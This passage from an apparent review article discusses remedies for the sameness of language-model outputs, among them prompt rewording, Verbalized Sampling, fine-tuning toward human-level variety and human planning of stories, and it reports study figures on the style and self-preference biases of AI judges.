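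The team therefore recommends keeping people involved where written criteria miss a lot, and suggests that AI may never surpass people at tasks such as creative writing. Their results only partly support that prediction, because the predictor that captured what the criteria missed was itself a small language model trained on millions of human choices. The gap is a reason to distrust a judge that uses only a written rubric, but it doesn't show that a model can't learn the rest from people.

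## Can variety be restored, and does that fix what matters?

Trying remedies for convergence is also a way to test what is causing the harm. If a remedy brings back varied wording, but people come up with no more ideas than before and AI judges make just as many mistakes, the uniform style wasn't causing those problems.

### Rewording the request

Jiang and colleagues concluded that developers would have to restore variety through training, because the models' answers remained similar under min-p, a sampling method designed to increase variety. Schaeffer and colleagues objected that one method's failure doesn't show whether others would work. The human ratings that min-p's own developers collected also show no gain in variety. Schaeffer's group therefore tried changing the prompt.

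The study compared "Write a metaphor about [topic]" with five other prompts. One asked for a creative metaphor, and another for an original one without clichés. A third suggested drawing on an unexpected domain, a fourth cast the model as a poet known for startling imagery, and a fifth told it to work out what most models would write and do something else. Fifteen models answered each prompt 50 times for each of twelve topics.

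All five prompts made the embeddings more varied. With the poet prompt, the effective rank (roughly, the number of independent directions in which the answers vary) rose from 43.7 to 120.2 across all the models and from 17.4 to 28.9 within a single model. The prompt with the largest gain also produced the shortest answers, so extra length doesn't explain the result.

The gain in ideas was much less certain. When a language model sorted the answers by core idea, the most common idea's share fell from 48 to about 35 per cent under the strongest prompts. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.34 to at most 3.99, a difference that chance could easily explain. The model also failed to classify 20 per cent of the original answers and 39 to 45 per cent of those from the strongest prompts. If many of the unclassified answers contained one-off ideas, the count understates the gain. Schaeffer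 and colleagues didn't establish whether the new metaphors were any good.

Rewording helps somewhat with the narrowing of ideas, because fewer people receive the most common one. It doesn't change the reward or the judges. However, *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* found that simple changes to prompts or sampling were not enough to restore variety in book reviews and code.

Telling a model to avoid the obvious answer can also just make it repeat the next most obvious one. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o for a random whole number from 1 to 100, and it chose 42 in 78 per cent of calls. When they told it not to pick 42, it chose 37 in 52 per cent of calls.

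### Verbalized Sampling

Zhang and colleagues designed Verbalized Sampling to get around the preference for typical answers without retraining the model. It works as follows:

1. The prompt asks for several answers, usually five, each with an estimate of its probability.
2. It tells the model to sample them at random, either from the full range of possible answers or only from those with a probability below a threshold such as 0.10.
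3. The user reads all the answers, or a program picks one, either at random or in proportion to the stated probabilities.

A model that has learned to give typical answers responds to a request for one joke with the most typical joke. Verbalized Sampling asks for several jokes with their probabilities, and the most typical response to that request is a list that resembles the range of jokes in the model's original training text. In one example, five ordinary requests for a joke about cars produced the same pun about a fork in the road each time, while Verbalized Sampling produced five different jokes.

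In creative writing, the method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety in meaning as ordinary requests did. After preference optimization, Tülu 3 70B kept about 67 per cent of its base model's variety with this method and 24 per cent without it. People also rated how similar pairs of texts were, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Type of text | One answer per request | A plain list | Verbalized Sampling |
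|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, almost all of the gain comes from asking for a list, and the probabilities add little. The probabilities seem to matter more for poems and stories. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that the method did about as well as, or worse than, simply asking for all the answers. On simple questions with up to 100 answers allowed, GPT-4o scored 92.8 per cent for coverage with the plain request and 77.6 per cent with Zhang and colleagues' original prompt.

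The standard version also lowers quality, especially in smaller models. Larger models avoided the drop when they reasoned before answering or produced the answers in several rounds. An AI judge scored quality, so the scores may reflect its biases.

In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues tested whether the extra variety is useful. They had two models write 1,000 mathematics problems with each method, then trained smaller models on them. The smaller models averaged 32.8 per cent on three sets of test problems beforehand. Training on problems from ordinary requests lowered the average to 30.6 per cent, while problems from plain lists raised it to 34.3 and those from Verbalized Sampling to 36.1. Rewording the same few problems would be unlikely to help this much, so Verbalized Sampling probably produced more varied content.

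Seeing five answers helps a person who wants ideas, but a group's choices may still converge if everyone sees much the same five and picks the most appealing. A developer can avoid this by giving the model different instructions for different users. Chen, He and colleagues (2026) automated this in *One Model, Many Modes* by having a model write candidate system prompts, the standing instructions that come before a user's request. Their program discards candidates that produce poor answers. From the rest, it repeatedly picks the prompt whose answers differ most from those of its closest match among the default prompt and the prompts already picked. Each request then gets one of the picked prompts at random.

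Across four tasks and three models, this method raised an AI judge's average score for variety from 1.92 to 3.43 out of 5, while quality fell from 3.72 to 3.30. Thirty pupils who ask the same question could then get different answers without having to know there was a problem. Like Verbalized Sampling, the method addresses the narrowing of ideas but leaves any fault in the reward uncorrected.

### Describing a range instead of drawing from it

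Jang and colleagues' main experiment helps to explain why asking for a range works. They told GPT-4o to answer A 70 per cent of the time and B 30 per cent, and it answered A in all 200 calls. When they asked it to describe the distribution, it gave the right percentages. They measured the error with the total variation distance:

TV(*p*, *q*) = ½ Σ |*p* − *q*|

The error is the share of answers that would have to change for the two distributions to match. If A should be the answer 70% of the time, always answering A gives an error of ½ × (0.3 + 0.3), or 0.3. Across five such tasks, eight ways of asking for one answer at a time had average errors of 0.43 to 0.52, while both ways of asking for a description had an error of 0.03.

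Raising the temperature can't close this gap. On some tasks, the log-probability of the model's most likely answer was more than 14 higher than that of the next. At temperature *T*, a difference of 14 gives odds of e^(14/*T*) to 1. That is over a million to one at a temperature of 1 and still about 1,100 to one at 2, the highest setting available. A 70/30 split would require a temperature of nearly 17.

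Describing the distribution was easy in these tasks because the request had stated the percentages. A harder test used 100 questions from American opinion surveys. The usual method, which has the model play many different people and adds up their answers, had an average error of 0.46, partly because the model rarely varied. When it answered one question 50 times as the same person, all 50 answers were identical in 57 per cent of cases. Asking once for the distribution of the public's answers cut the error by more than half, to 0.22. Over a fifth of the answers would still have to change to match the survey results.

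A developer can therefore ask the model for a range and have an ordinary program choose from it at random. Jang and colleagues found that when each simulated person must answer separately, shuffling the options and rephrasing the question reduced the error by 21 per cent.

### Training for variety

Prompts work only when someone uses them. Fine-tuning on many people's answers can change what the model does by default, and it lets developers aim for a particular level of variety. Skobelev and colleagues measure that level with the ratio

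R = (chance that two of the model's answers match) / (chance that two people's answers match)

A ratio of 1 means the model is as varied as people, and a ratio of 2 means it has half as many effective choices as they do. Suppose people compare time to a river in 40 per cent of answers, to a thief and a healer in 20 per cent each, and to a candle and a sculptor in 10 per cent each. Two people's answers then match 26 per cent of the time. If the model's shares for the same comparisons are 78, 10, 10, 1 and 1 per cent, two of its answers match about 63 per cent of the time. Dividing 63 by 26 gives an R of about 2.4.

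A model can also be too varied. If 90 per cent of people give one answer and 10 per cent another, while the model splits 60/40, R is 0.52/0.82, or about 0.63. Before fine-tuning on human-written programs, the four models had R values from 0.74 to 1.64. Fine-tuning moved these values towards 1 from both above and below.

But R doesn't show whether the model gives the same answers as people. If a model compared time to a thief as often as people compare it to a river, R could be 1 even though the model preferred a different cliché. The experiments used small models on surveys and code, so they don't show that the method would produce a better range of stories. Later preference training could also narrow the model's output again.

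Other methods try to keep or recover variety the model once had. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) restores the base model's parameters in some of the assistant's layers. On open-ended questions, this gave the most variety of the methods compared while keeping most answers correct, and it also worked when combined with Verbalized Sampling. *PRISM* (2026) trains a model to produce varied answers on demand, so that reinforcement learning has more than one kind of solution to reward. This preserved variety in mathematics and code during training.

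All of these methods address the narrowing of ideas. PRISM also changes which answers the reward scores, but a reward that favours tidy lists over sound reasoning would still do so if the answers were more varied. To fix that, developers have to change the reward and check it against people's judgement.

### Which part should a person do?

People can also restore variety by doing some of the work themselves. In Li and colleagues' writing chains, a person added much more variety by planning or revising a story than by drafting or reviewing it.

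Raters found the stories less creative when a person had revised them, but they found stories with a human plan as creative as those the AI wrote alone. The planners also still enjoyed the task. Planning is therefore the best stage for a person to keep if they want a story that is both good and unusual.

The raters weren't experts, and they may have enjoyed the AI's polish as much as its invention. Each participant also did only one stage, whereas a real writer could both plan and revise a story. Still, the result is strong evidence that style isn't the whole problem, because the stories with human plans became more varied even though an AI wrote and revised every sentence. Human planning works on ideas directly and doesn't require a better reward or judge.

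### Correcting AI judges

A remedy for judges can reduce bias without reducing error. Bias is a consistent lean towards certain answers, such as those from the judge's own model family, while error is any wrong verdict. A judge that picked winners by tossing a coin would be unbiased but wrong half the time.

Panels of judges from different model families mainly reduce bias. In Awuni and colleagues' experiment, changing the mix of judges from an equal panel of four families changed 18.5 per cent of outcomes. An equal panel gives each of those families one judge that favours it, though a model from a fifth family would have none. But when two human annotators gave the same verdict, the panel still matched it only 57.1 per cent of the time. Always giving the most common verdict would have matched it 42.1 per cent of the time.

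Panels also don't reliably beat their best member. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, nine models from seven families judged how pairs of statements were related. On one dataset, the panel was right 72.0 per cent of the time and its best judge 71.8 per cent. On another, the panel scored 77.7 per cent and the best judge 84.2. If the judges had been just as accurate individually but made their errors independently, the panel would have reached about 94 per cent on the first dataset. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11 per cent of such gaps between actual and independent panels. A panel can still protect a developer from relying on a poor judge when there are no human-graded answers to show which judge is best.

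*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) likewise found that panels were not clearly better than the best single judge. It also examined 83 confident mistakes by Jev, a cheaper kind of judge, and in 82 of them the middle verdict of three language models was the same wrong answer. Some of these mistakes could be errors in the answer key, but that probably doesn't explain the whole pattern.

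Controlling for style is meant to address the risk that polish hides a flaw. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five AI judges pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one in Markdown. The bias score, which is the share of verdicts for the formatted answer minus the share for the plain one, was 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, but only 0.10 for GPT-4o. On 30 of the pairs, two people chose the formatted answer 57 per cent of the time on average, while four of the AI judges chose it 73 to 97 per cent of the time.

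The table shows how three remedies affected Claude Sonnet 4. The last column is the closer test of whether style hides flaws, because the worse answer in each of its pairs has some superficial appeal.

| Instructions to the judge | Style bias | Agreement with people, ordinary pairs | Correct verdicts, misleading pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 0.68 | 58.0% | 74.0% |
| Judge both orders, call a tie if the verdicts differ | Little change | 58.8% | 70.0% |
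| Reason step by step | 0.49 | 65.2% | 87.0% |
| Both of these, plus a rubric | 0.73 | 69.5% | 78.0% |

The combined method improved agreement on ordinary pairs the most but made the style bias slightly worse. A judge can therefore become more accurate without becoming less biased about style. Judging each pair in both orders can add errors, because it turns some correct verdicts into ties. GPT-4o's score on the misleading pairs fell from 73.4 to 62.3 per cent. Reasoning step by step reduced both bias and error for Claude but didn't change Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on the misleading pairs.

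Soumik also recommends giving all answers the same formatting before judging them, but didn't test this. The closest evidence comes from Fein and colleagues, whose corrections to reward models slightly lowered the models' general accuracy, so removing a bias doesn't automatically correct other mistakes. When developers train a model on such scores, controlling for style also addresses the worry about the reward, because it stops the model from earning points for formatting alone.

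Human spot checks add information that the models don't already share. Suppose an AI judge gives 10,000 policy memos an average of 8.2 out of 10. On a random sample of 200, human scores average 6.9 and the judge's average 8.1. Subtracting that 1.2-point difference from 8.2 gives a corrected average of 7.0 for the whole set. This removes the judge's overall leniency but doesn't identify which of the other 9,800 memos are bad.

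A small check can also miss a rare flaw. If one memo in 100 contains dangerous advice, readers who check a random sample of 100 have a 37 per cent chance of missing every such memo, even if they notice the flaw whenever they see it. With a sample of 300, the chance falls to about 5 per cent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* cites a proof by Florian Dorner and colleagues that if the judge is no more capable than the model it grades, using it cannot reduce the number of human grades needed by more than half, whatever the correction method.

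### When variety does harm

More variety is not always an improvement. *Generative Monoculture* notes that uniformity can help in programming, where models more often produce efficient code. Dhingra adds that programs can vary in form as long as they give the correct result. When a question has one right answer, responses that make different claims about it can't all be right.

One request can call for both consistency and variety. Dhingra gives the example of someone asking how to manage severe chronic pain. The facts about drug interactions should be the same in every answer, and no answer should suggest a dangerous dose. But the person may benefit from a range of treatments, including therapy as well as medicines.

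Zhang and colleagues found that Verbalized Sampling kept nearly all answers correct on questions such as "Name a US state". Those questions have at least 20 right answers, so the result doesn't show that the method is safe for a question about a drug dose. A developer could ask a model for varied treatment options, then check each one against the same medical guideline before showing it to the patient.
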